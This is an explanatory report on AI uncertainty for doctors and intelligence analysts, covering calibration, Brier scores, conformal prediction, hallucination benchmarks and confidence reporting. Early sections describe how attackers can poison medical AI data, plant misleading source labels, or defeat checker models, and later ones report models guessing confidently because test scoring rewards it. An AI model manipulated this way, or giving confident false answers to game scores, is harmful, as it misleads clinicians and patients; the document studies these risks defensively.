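In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and add the altered inputs, with the correct answers, to its training data. Galil and El-Yaniv found that the standard form gave little protection against attacks on confidence. This is not surprising, since standard adversarial training rewards the network for keeping the right answer, and their attack never changes the answer. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained confidence estimators to resist attack and found that they became less informative as they became more robust. In the extreme case, an estimator that gave every answer a score of 50% would be impossible to manipulate but could not help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

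A certified bound is mathematically proven, and the linear sepsis adviser has a simple one. If nobody has changed any input by more than 0.02, the reported log-odds are within 1 of their value before tampering. A reported risk of 30% could then originally have been anything from 14% to 54%, so the doctor can't tell whether it was above the 20% threshold for treatment. But a reported risk above about 40% must originally have been above the threshold, and one below about 8% must have been below it. The doctor can act on these reports even if the attacker knows every weight.

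The guarantee fails if the adversary makes one large change instead of many small ones. It also does not cover poisoned training data, because a poisoned model can keep giving the same wrong answer when the input changes slightly. Bounds are also much harder to calculate for large neural networks. Khanmohammadi and colleagues note that existing methods can limit how much a probability changes, or guarantee how often a list of possible answers contains the true one. None of the methods they discuss guarantees that right answers will keep higher confidence than wrong ones.

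Provenance checks can keep an anonymous web page out of a system's sources, but they do not show that the material is true. They are also weak against insiders. Abtahi and colleagues consider radiology technicians, laboratory staff and research coordinators, who add data as part of their jobs, so their false entries would come from a genuine source. The results for GPT-5.4 suggest that the source label should come from the hospital's record system, since an adversary can write "according to the consultant" in the text itself.

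Corroboration works only if the adversary cannot reach the second source. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested a separate model as a check on the first. It stayed reliable when the attacker had no access to it, became less reliable when the attacker could send it questions, and failed as completely as the original when the attacker had full access. Suppose an adversary has a 10% chance of corrupting each of two sources. If the chances are independent, the adversary corrupts both 1% of the time, but if the same password opens both, this rises to 10%. A new blood sample is a better check on an altered laboratory record than a second program that reads the same record.

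Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing models from several suppliers and versions from different dates, and asking staff to investigate disagreements. Nobody has validated this method in hospitals. It would also miss poisoned public text that all the suppliers had used for training.

### Are real attacks too rare to matter?

Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments, so a hospital might reasonably spend its money on more common problems. Abtahi and colleagues describe eight ways to poison medical systems but stress that none is a documented incident, and they have low confidence in three of them. Few people would gain from a false sepsis score for a single patient. An insurer or drug company could gain from a small bias across thousands of patients, though having a motive is not evidence that either has attacked a system.

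The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because a successful attack can look like an ordinary error. If each attack had a one in ten chance of becoming public, there would be a 59% chance that none of five attacks would become public. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months, though this is a judgement and not a measurement.

Rarity also makes alarms for corrupt answers less useful, as it does with the warnings about unfamiliar patients. If ten of 10,000 answers were corrupt, a monitor that caught 78% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5% would also flag about 500 sound answers, so a hospital needs a quick way to check flagged answers.

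In the sepsis example, if the adviser reports 14%, the doctor should treat on suspicion alone only if she sees at least a 39% chance that someone has lowered the figure from 30%. A repeat test that exposed the tampering would prevent 0.5 units of expected harm, so if the test itself added 0.01 units, it would be worth ordering at a 2% chance of tampering. Some precautions are worthwhile even without an adversary. As Linzmayer and Elhadad point out, a mistaken diagnosis that doctors copy from note to note can mislead a model just as a planted sentence can.

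In war, the adversary's motive is much stronger, because almost any error by one side can help the other. Armies used decoys and camouflage long before AI. But there is little public evidence about manipulation of military AI. Sample and Eggers judged in 2020 that none of the attacks on their list was a greater concern than standard cybersecurity risks. Public accounts of the Minab strike point to an outdated record, and those of the Chinese ship incident point to a chatbot's mistake. Neither set of accounts suggests that an enemy interfered with the system.

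These cases support giving ordinary faults attention first. They do not show that manipulation is rare in war, since attackers want to keep successful methods secret and victims may not know they were deceived or may not want to admit it. An enemy may also save a method for an important battle, so a system's good record in minor operations is weak evidence that it will be reliable in a major one. A commander whose system reports an undefended route should consider whether the enemy could have staged what the sensors detected, and send someone to look if there is time.

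## Calibration of stated probabilities

A doctor who cannot inspect an AI adviser or explain why it works can still compare its stated probabilities with what happened to earlier patients. The adviser is calibrated if they match, so that, for example, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk of sepsis develop sepsis. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace this standard to a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid and explain it with weather forecasts. For every probability *t*, it should rain on about a fraction *t* of the days for which the forecast was *t*.

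A weaker standard requires only that the average forecast match the overall frequency, and an adviser can meet it even if every forecast is wrong. Suppose it forecasts a 30% risk of illness for each of 200 patients and 5% for each of 800 others, and 10% of each group falls ill. The average forecast and the overall rate of illness are both 10%, but the actual risk is a third of the forecast in the first group and double the forecast in the second.

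Perfectly calibrated probabilities can still be useless. If 10% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis, a program that gives every patient a 10% risk is calibrated, but it doesn't help the doctor choose whom to treat. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event occurs than to cases where it does not. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives an example of perfect discrimination with poor calibration, in which someone reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. The numbers separate right answers from wrong ones, but the answers given 99% confidence are always wrong. The kidney injury models in veterans' hospitals drifted towards this kind of failure, as they continued to rank patients well but increasingly overstated their risk.

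Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than a failure to distinguish between patients with different risks. Given enough outcomes, someone can work out how often the event occurred at each stated probability and replace that probability with the observed frequency. This correction still assigns the same probability to any two patients to whom the adviser gave the same number.

### The Brier score

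The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It is the average, over all patients, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for illness and 0 for health. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the patient falls ill and 0.09 if not.

If the true risk is *p* and the adviser states *f*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)², which is lowest when *f* equals *p*. Lower scores are better, so overstating or understating the risk worsens the expected score. When the true risk is 10%, stating 10% gives an expected score of 0.09, while stating 30% gives 0.13.

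When an adviser uses only a few different numbers, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

reliability error = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²

resolution = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*o*ₖ − *o*)²

base-rate uncertainty = *o*(1 − *o*)

Here *N* is the number of patients, *n*ₖ is the number who received the probability *p*ₖ, *o*ₖ is the fraction of them who fell ill, and *o* is the fraction of all patients who fell ill. The reliability error is zero for a calibrated adviser. Resolution measures how far the illness rate in each group differs from the overall rate, so it is zero for an adviser that gives everyone the same probability. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on how common the illness is, so the adviser has no influence on it.

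Suppose two hospitals use the same sepsis adviser. At each hospital, it assigns a 30% probability of sepsis to 200 of 1,000 patients and a 5% probability to the other 800.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ill among the 200 given "30%" | 60 | 20 |
| Ill among the 800 given "5%" | 40 | 40 |
| Reliability error | 0 | 0.008 |
| Resolution | 0.010 | 0.0004 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.090 | 0.0564 |
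| Brier score | 0.080 | 0.064 |
| Loss from treating the 200 | 140 | 180 |
| Loss from waiting | 240 | 80 |

The adviser is perfectly calibrated at the first hospital. At the second, only 10% of the patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk are ill, and it barely distinguishes the two groups. Its Brier score is still better at the second hospital, because fewer patients there are ill and a prediction of "healthy" is right more often. A manager who compared the two scores would wrongly conclude that the adviser worked better at the second hospital.

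The last two rows use the harm values from the sepsis example, 1 unit for a needless treatment and 4 for a missed case. Following the adviser and treating the 200 patients reduces total harm by 100 units at the first hospital and increases it by 100 at the second.

A fairer comparison is between the adviser and a program that gives every patient the local base rate. That program has no reliability error and no resolution, so its score equals the base-rate uncertainty. The adviser scores better than the program at the first hospital (0.080 against 0.090) and worse at the second (0.064 against 0.0564). Readers need the base rate as well as the Brier score to tell whether an adviser does better than such a program.

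### Recalibration

The second hospital could fix the reliability error by reading every "30%" as 10%. Twenty cases among 200 patients put the true rate between about 7% and 15%, below the 20% treatment threshold. The Brier score would fall to 0.056, and the doctor would correctly wait. But the adviser would be of little use, because its advice would no longer lead the hospital to treat anyone. Recalibration can't restore the resolution the adviser lost when it moved to the second hospital.

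Most models output many different probabilities, so developers usually fit a smooth correction. The best-known for neural networks is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017 because modern networks' probabilities often matched outcomes poorly. For a yes-or-no prediction, it divides the log-odds by a single number, the temperature *T*. With *T* = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so 90% falls to 75% and 10% rises to 25%. A temperature above 1 moves probabilities towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them towards 0% or 100%. The ranking of cases by probability stays the same. To choose *T*, developers take cases that they kept out of training and find the value that makes the observed outcomes most probable. They need few cases because they are fitting only one number.

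Adjusting the temperature alone can be insufficient to correct every group's probabilities. Lowering the second hospital's 30% to 10% would require a *T* of about 0.39, but that would also lower the 5%, which was already correct, to roughly 0.05%. Combining a temperature of about 2.8 with a constant downward shift in the log-odds would fix both groups, though a third group with its own error might need another correction.

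Distribution shift causes a more basic problem. Developers who had only the first hospital's records would correctly conclude that the adviser needed no correction there, but they could not learn from those records what "30%" would mean at the second hospital. *JUCAL* describes a related fault within a single model. Neural networks tend to stay overconfident about cases far from their training data, and ordinary recalibration cannot change how a model ranks cases by uncertainty. The recalibrated model is therefore often too confident about unfamiliar patients and too cautious about familiar ones, with errors that cancel out in the average.

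Its remedy is a second constant for ensembles. The first, *c*₁, is an ordinary temperature. The second, *c*₂, stretches or shrinks the disagreement between the models. If *z*ₘ is the log-odds from one model and *z̄* the average over all of them, the adjusted value is:

*z*ₘ′ = [(1 − *c*₂)*z̄* + *c*₂*z*ₘ] / *c*₁

If three models give risks of 10%, 30% and 50%, with *c*₁ = 1 and *c*₂ = 2, their adjusted risks are about 3%, 34% and 73%. The average rises from 30% to 37%, closer to complete uncertainty (50%). If all three models give 30%, their adjusted risks stay at 30%. The correction therefore mainly affects cases where the models disagree, whereas a single temperature would have changed both averages equally.

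On text classification tasks, this reduced the average penalty for misplaced confidence by up to 15% compared with earlier calibration methods, and five models with two constants could do better than fifty models with one. The method still treats disagreement between models as a sign of ignorance. Multiplying zero disagreement by a constant still gives zero, so the method would not have helped with the networks that agreed on 50% in Young's two-region problem or with the forecasts that all showed Hurricane Lee weakening. Developers also have to choose both constants using cases they already have.

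### Prediction sets

A different approach gives up on a single probability and offers the doctor a list of possible answers that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The usual way to build such a prediction set is conformal prediction. It works with any model that scores the possible answers:

1. Set aside *n* past cases that played no part in training.
2. For each one, calculate a surprise score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
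3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. For a new patient, list every answer whose surprise score would be no higher than *q*.

With 99 past cases, *q* is the 90th lowest score. If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, that patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places, and whenever it does, the list contains the true answer. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad or its probabilities are miscalibrated, although a bad model produces long lists.

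The first hospital could use its 1,000 patients as the past cases. Among the healthy patients, 760 have a surprise score of 0.05 and 140 have a score of 0.30. Among the ill patients, 60 have a score of 0.70 and 40 have a score of 0.95. The 901st score, counting up from the lowest, is 0.70, so an answer goes on the list if the adviser gives it a probability of at least 30%. Patients given a 5% risk get the list "no sepsis". Patients given a 30% risk get "sepsis or no sepsis", which amounts to abstention because the doctor must decide without help.

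These lists contain the correct answer for 96% of all patients, above the 90% target, but for only 60% of those who have sepsis. If the hospital had set the target at 89%, *q* would have dropped to 0.30 and every patient would have received the list "no sepsis", which is correct for the 90% of patients without sepsis and wrong for everyone who has it.

The guarantee is an average, so it can hide large differences between groups. If the lists contain the true answer for 92% of nine-tenths of patients and 72% of the remaining tenth, the overall rate is 90%. The smaller group, which might be patients with weakened immune systems, gets a list that omits the true answer three and a half times as often as the larger group. A hospital can run the procedure separately for each known group, but each needs at least nine past cases before a 90% list can leave anything out, and far more before the lists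 are consistently useful. Dividing patients into groups still doesn't provide a guarantee for an individual patient. *Personalised Uncertainty Quantification in Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of workshops at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, puts guarantees for individuals first among eight unsolved challenges.

The assumption that old and new cases come from the same source fails whenever patients or practices change. If sepsis became three times as common among the 800 low-risk patients, the lists would miss 120 cases in 1,000 instead of 40, and the rate would fall to 88%. Other changes leave the rate the same. At the second hospital, the lists would still be right for 96% of patients, even though treating the 200 has become a mistake. The doctor's decision depends on whether the risk is above 20%, but a prediction set only shows which diagnoses remain possible.

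### Three kinds of confidence in a language model

Unlike a sepsis score, a written answer often does not come as a number, so developers have to extract one, which they do in three main ways.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token before it writes one. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the letters A to D can serve as a forecast. Token probabilities are harder to use for free text, because a model can express the same diagnosis in dozens of ways, and the probability of one particular sentence depends on its wording as well as on the diagnosis.

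Kalai and colleagues explain why these probabilities are often well calibrated after the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict a large body of text. If scaling the model's higher probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, training has not finished, and further training should remove the discrepancy. The second stage trains the model for other goals, such as giving answers that people rate highly, and the argument does not cover it. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests this may be because the programs that score answers during this stage tend to rate confident ones higher.

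Stated confidence is what the model writes when a user asks how sure it is. It is the easiest kind for a doctor to obtain, but most studies find it too high. It can differ from the model's token probabilities. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) cites work by Tian and colleagues in which chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their internal probabilities. Before relying on any kind of confidence measure, a hospital has to test it on the model it plans to use.

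The third method is to ask a model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Anyone who saw all three answers would have discounted them. Repetition is less effective at exposing systematic mistakes. When they asked the same model how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, but the right answer is 1. A user who relied on the most frequent answer would have been most confident in a wrong number.

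### Why training can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues give two reasons why language models produce confident falsehoods. The first applies even if the training text contains no errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays after pretraining. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that a model which predicts text well must sometimes produce falsehoods, even under ideal conditions.

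"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" uses "calibrated" to mean that the probabilities of the text a model generates match those of real text. Its theorem does not imply that a model whose stated confidence is reliable must mislead its users. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never produces a falsehood. A doctor needs a system that declines to answer when it should, and the theorem does not rule that out.

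Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores an average of 0.3 points by guessing and none by declining to answer, so tuning models to score well on these tests encourages guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined used this scoring.

They propose announcing a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. With a probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is:

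*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of −6. The arithmetic is the same as for the treatment threshold, with the penalty corresponding to the harm from acting wrongly. Kalai and colleagues concede that the right penalty depends on the use and the user, and they defend fixed targets mainly because test designers could agree on them.

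The argument about scoring is logically sound, but it does not show how much of the guessing comes from test scores. Developers also train models to please users, who may prefer a definite answer. Some wrong answers are not guesses at all, because a model can repeat a common misconception from its training text as confidently as it states a fact.

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test that penalises guessing. Models must answer 6,000 questions without a search tool. The questions cover 42 topics in six fields, including health and law, and ask for short facts that only an expert is likely to know. One health question asks how many arteries cross the pelvic brim to enter the lesser pelvis in adult men. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) prints a sample question with its instructions, which tell the model that it is better to admit ignorance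 than to give a wrong answer.

Another language model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The "hallucination rate" is a different fraction:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it did not give the right one. It does not directly measure what share of the model's answers are wrong. A model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong out of 100 has a rate of 100%. One that gets 10 right and 9 wrong and declines the other 81 has a rate of 10%, although nearly half of its answers are wrong.

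Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, dropped questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Argon (4%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) have the lowest hallucination rates on it, followed by Command A+ (14%). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its main score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and has a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's main score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply an accuracy of about 59%.

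| | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Share of right and wrong answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | about 69% | 24% |

Whether Fable or Carbon is the better source of facts depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Per hundred questions, Fable gives about nine more right answers than Carbon and seventeen more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore better if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good, which is likely for drug doses and less likely for a list of ideas that someone will check anyway.

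These rates can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% on the earlier question set, compared with 92% for its predecessor, while its accuracy rose slightly. In late 2025, the best main score was 4.8. Only three of the 36 models tested had more right answers than wrong ones, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

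The test measures recall of isolated facts by a model that cannot look anything up. A clinician's question usually comes with a patient's record, and many systems search for documents before answering, so the 69% rate on this test may not hold on a ward. Calling a wrong answer a "guess" is also an interpretation, because the grader cannot tell whether the model's internal probabilities were spread over ten possibilities or concentrated on a single false one. A stricter confidence threshold would suppress the first kind of error but not the second.

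### Getting a model to decline

The simplest abstention method is to withhold any answer when the system's confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes both wrong and right answers, and how many of each depends on discrimination, which is how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows that a model can give fewer false answers by abstaining more often. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8% of subjects accurately, but Llama gave false descriptions of 30% and Gemma of 59%. Llama gave fewer because it declined more often, which works out at about 31% of the time, compared with 3% for Gemma. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, and a clinician might soon stop consulting an adviser that declines so often. The paper recommends that a system tell the user where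 to find reliable information when it declines to answer.

Methods for deciding when a model should decline to answer differ in whether they tend to refuse needlessly or miss errors. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) compared 14 of them by precision, the share of refusals that avoided a wrong answer, and recall, the share of would-be wrong answers that the method caught. Most had higher precision than recall, so their refusals were usually justified but they missed many errors. One method that uses several models had much higher recall, which is more useful for recommending a drug dose than for searching the literature. The confidence threshold for answering should also depend on how accurate the human who takes over is. If the human is right about 60% of the cases passed to them, the system should still answer those on which it has a 70% chance of being right, assuming its mistakes and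 the human's are equally harmful.

### Does confidence track a model's own errors?

Psychologists call people's ability to judge their own judgements "metacognition", and several papers from 2026 apply their methods for measuring it to language models. These methods address a weakness in the usual measures, which tend to make a model look good at judging its own answers when a task is easy for it. The evidence that separates right answers from wrong ones is stronger on an easy task, so the model can score well even if its confidence makes poor use of that evidence.

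Servajean and Servajean correct for this with a ratio. They first measure how well a model distinguishes two kinds of sentence, a quantity called *d*′:

*d*′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Meta-*d*′ is the value of *d*′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. If meta-*d*′ divided by *d*′ is 1, the ratings use all the information available for the answers. If it is 0.5, the ratings are only as good as those of an ideal judge with half the sensitivity.

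GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 were tested on at least 10,000 sentences for each of three tasks: classifying a sentence as positive or negative, telling speech from writing, and detecting whether the word "the" had been deleted. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90, so the confidence ratings were informative but never optimal. A common uncorrected measure mostly reflected how easy the task was, and could reverse a comparison between one model on one task and another model on a different task.

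In a second experiment, the researchers told the models that one of the two answers would be very risky if wrong. In most cases the models then gave that answer less readily, and GPT-5 did so on every task. This could be useful in a system that acts alone, but it can mislead a doctor. If she mentions that a missed infection would be a disaster, the system may answer "sepsis" on weaker evidence. If she then applies her own four-to-one weighting to that answer, she counts the same harm twice. She would do better to ask for a probability without mentioning the stakes, although the researchers did not test whether stated probabilities shift in the same way.

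*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) made a similar correction for token probabilities, using 224,000 answers from four small models. The amount of information in the models' confidence differed by a factor of almost two and was not higher in the more accurate models. Ranking the models by this amount or by how much accuracy they gained from abstaining gave the same order, though with only four models a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24. All four did worst on questions about science and technology.

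A model's confidence may track its errors without reflecting knowledge of its own limits. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* reports that a model's stated confidence predicts another model's performance about as well as its own. Stated confidence seems to reflect how hard the question is for language models in general. This can help a doctor identify hard questions, whose answers she would want to check. But if two systems disagree about her patient, she has little reason to follow the one with the higher stated confidence.

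Training can improve confidence estimates. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering factual questions, whether they would answer correctly. They found that the trained confidence mixes two signals, and they conclude that such training may not teach models to detect the errors they make confidently. Those are the errors a doctor is least likely to catch. It is also unclear whether longer reasoning helps. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that long chains of reasoning can make a model's answers better but its assessment of them worse, while other studies have found that calibration improves with more reasoning. Both findings could be true, because the first concerns how well a model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones and the second concerns calibration.

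### Calibration and the four sources of doubt

Calibration helps most with opacity. The doctor at the first hospital can act on "30%" without knowing how the adviser produced it, because she knows what happened to earlier patients who were given that number. She still can't tell whether the number takes into account an operation her patient had yesterday.

It supplies no theory, but local outcomes can partly replace one. Nobody at the second hospital could have predicted that events the adviser rated at 30% would happen only 10% of the time there, but the outcomes of 200 patients are enough to show it. Until then, doctors who follow the adviser treat people who should have waited. A commander who faces one or two comparable situations in a career never sees enough outcomes to make this correction.

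Local recalibration also corrects for training data from the wrong population, provided that local outcomes are recorded accurately. Otherwise, it can make good advice worse. If the hospital's doctors miss half of sepsis cases, its analysts will lower a correct probability of 30% to 15%, and the doctor will wait when she should treat. The calibration chart will not reveal the error, because it uses the same records.

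Calibration offers almost no protection against manipulation. Suppose a system correctly assigns 300 patients a 14% risk of sepsis, and 42 of them have it. An adversary then alters the records of five other patients with sepsis so that they also receive 14%. The hospital now counts 47 cases among 305 patients, or 15%, which is well within the variation expected from chance. The conformal guarantee also fails, because an adversary who chooses which records to alter breaks the assumption that new cases come from the same source as old ones.

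Nobody can check calibration on a single case. If a patient's stated risk is 30%, either outcome is consistent with that forecast, because about three in ten such patients should fall ill. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. On a single case, a correct forecast can even score worse than an incorrect one. If a patient whose true risk is 10% falls ill, the accurate forecast of 10% has a Brier score of 0.81, while a mistaken forecast of 30% has a better (lower) score of 0.49.

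A calibrated 30% may also cover some patients with a true risk of 10% and others with a true risk of 50%. If the doctor can tell which group her patient is in, perhaps from a blood test the adviser never received, she should use that group's rate and wait if it is 10%.

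## Reporting uncertainty to decision-makers

Even a well-calibrated estimate can mislead a doctor who does not know what it is based on. Suppose two hospitals treat patients whose estimated risk of sepsis is above 20%, and each has a patient with an estimated risk of 30%. The first hospital's estimate is based on ten earlier patients, three of whom had sepsis, and the second's on 1,000, of whom 300 did. If none of the next ten such patients at each hospital have sepsis, the first estimate falls to 15%, below the treatment threshold, while the second falls only to 29.7%. Doctors at both hospitals should treat if they have to decide immediately, but the doctor at the first has much more to gain from finding out what happened to similar patients elsewhere.

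A good report states both how likely an outcome is and how well supported that estimate is. Combining the two in one number causes confusion. For example, if an AI adviser raised a poorly supported risk estimate from 30% to 50% to show its uncertainty, a doctor would think the risk was higher and have more reason to treat.

### Likelihood and confidence in British intelligence

British intelligence analysts report likelihood and confidence separately. They express likelihood using the Probability Yardstick, an official scale that gives each term a probability range. "Likely" means roughly 55% to 75%, "unlikely" 25% to 35%, and "highly unlikely" 10% to 20%. They use the Analytical Confidence Rating, which can be low, moderate or high, to describe the quality of the evidence and reasoning. For example, analysts might judge an attack this month unlikely, with low confidence because they depend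 on a single informant. If intercepted messages and several unconnected informants all supported the same judgment, the analysts might still write "unlikely", but with high confidence.

These standards grew partly out of the Iraq war. The Butler Review of 2004 found that several key judgements about Iraqi weapons had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them (Hughes, Carter et al., 2024, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*). The government responded by creating the office of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets analysts' standards.

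A reader who sees "likely, low confidence" may still treat the event as less than likely. That counts the weakness of the evidence twice, because the analyst already allowed for it when choosing the word "likely".

### What senior officials wanted to know

The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for British ministers, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned Hughes and colleagues to study how analysts should report findings that rest partly on AI. The researchers work at or with CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. Between June 2023 and January 2024 they held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly from government. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials used invented outputs from a machine-learning classifier to discuss a fictional threat to an election.

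The officials examined the AI findings much more closely than they usually would other intelligence. All were uncomfortable with outputs nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from sources people could understand. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to establish the cause. They would have used its findings to start an investigation, but not as the sole basis for high-stakes action.

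Technical detail helped some officials but excluded others. A minority asked how developers had trained and tested the system, and those with technical knowledge led the conversation. One of the other officials said afterwards, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." The officials thought it essential to have an expert in the room, and some wanted a briefing beforehand.

The exercise is useful evidence of what officials say they need, but it was small, and the participants knew that researchers were watching them. No comparison group received the same findings from a human source, so the exercise can't show how much of the caution was due to AI. It also didn't test whether the extra information would have led to better decisions. The wish for corroboration is still reasonable, because a second source can expose an error that the system's own confidence score would not reveal.

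### Compressing a system into one rating

Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the technical evidence in stages. An analyst would start with information about a model's training data and origin, along with several measures of its errors. They would reduce these to two qualities, the model's accuracy and its consistency in the past, and then combine the two into a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help determine both the Yardstick term and the confidence statement in the final assessment.

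The case for compressing information about uncertainty is that ministers have little time. One interviewee thought a report had failed if its reader needed any skill to interpret it. The researchers also mention evidence to Britain's Covid-19 inquiry that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had struggled with statistics and charts.

A single rating can hide a difference that should change the decision. Suppose two systems each examine 1,000 social media accounts, and a foreign government secretly runs 100 of them.

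| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts flagged | 50 | 150 |
| Flagged accounts that are foreign-run | 50 (100%) | 100 (67%) |
| Foreign-run accounts missed | 50 | 0 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |

If both systems have performed this way for years, they are equally accurate and equally consistent, and would presumably get the same rating. But a minister who wants to accuse a foreign government of running a particular account should prefer the first system, because a third of the accounts the second one flags are innocent. A minister who wants to know whether an unflagged account is safe should prefer the second. The rating also leaves out where the training data came from, so a reader can't tell whether it included accounts in the relevant language.

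To limit this loss, Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered report, with a main text that everyone can read and a technical annex available on request. But readers have to know what to ask for, and most of the officials in the exercise did not ask. In the example, it would be better to put one plain sentence in the main text: "About a third of the accounts this system flags are innocent."

Most research participants thought that final reports usually needed to state only that AI had played a part, because the analyst remains responsible for checking the system. The case of the Chinese ship shows the danger of omitting even that, since the report's standard format concealed that a chatbot had identified the cargo. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls this "uncertainty laundering", meaning that a weakly supported output loses its signs of doubt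 when someone turns it into a polished document. The paper recommends showing the exact passages that support a claim and keeping evidence separate from inference.

In 2024 the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards for the AI systems it used. Hughes and colleagues called for a formal accreditation programme, and for PHIA guidance with standard terms for AI's limitations and a threshold for disclosing its use. However, *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a review for the US Department of Energy, cites work suggesting that certificates raise novices' trust in AI but can lower the trust of experts, who may see them as marketing.

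### Numbers, words, ranges, sets and silence

A sepsis adviser could report the same doubtful case in at least five ways.

| Format | What the doctor sees | What she still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "30% risk of sepsis" | How good the basis for the 30% is |
| Word | "Sepsis is unlikely" | Whether the risk is above her treatment threshold |
| Range | "Between 10% and 50%" | Which part of the range is more plausible |
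| Prediction set | "Sepsis or no sepsis" | How likely each answer is |
| Abstention | "No estimate for this patient" | Anything useful the system had found |

Words are easy to read, but they can suggest the wrong action. On the Yardstick, a 30% risk is "unlikely", which sounds like a reason to wait. But if the threshold for treatment is 20%, the doctor should treat. She could learn to treat "unlikely" cases and wait with "highly unlikely" ones, but then she would be translating the words back into numbers. Printing both, as in "unlikely (about 30%)", avoids this problem and has almost no downside.

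Changing the format of a probability may not be enough to make readers' judgements consistent. Dreslin and Baweja describe an experiment by Dhami and colleagues that compared verbal terms with visual displays of probability. Intelligence analysts were slightly more sensitive to the words, but their judgements were inconsistent whichever format they saw.

A range settles a decision only when all of it falls on one side of the threshold for acting. A prediction set, which lists the plausible answers, is better suited to choices among several diagnoses. For example, a doctor given the set "pneumonia or a blood clot" can narrow down which tests to order.

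A system can present the arguments for each answer along with reporting its uncertainty. Schaekermann and colleagues, whose work Dreslin and Baweja review, built an assistant that flagged cases on which experts were likely to disagree and gave arguments for the competing classifications. Experts who used it reviewed a larger share of the contentious cases, but how accurately they corrected the labels depended on how relevant the arguments were.

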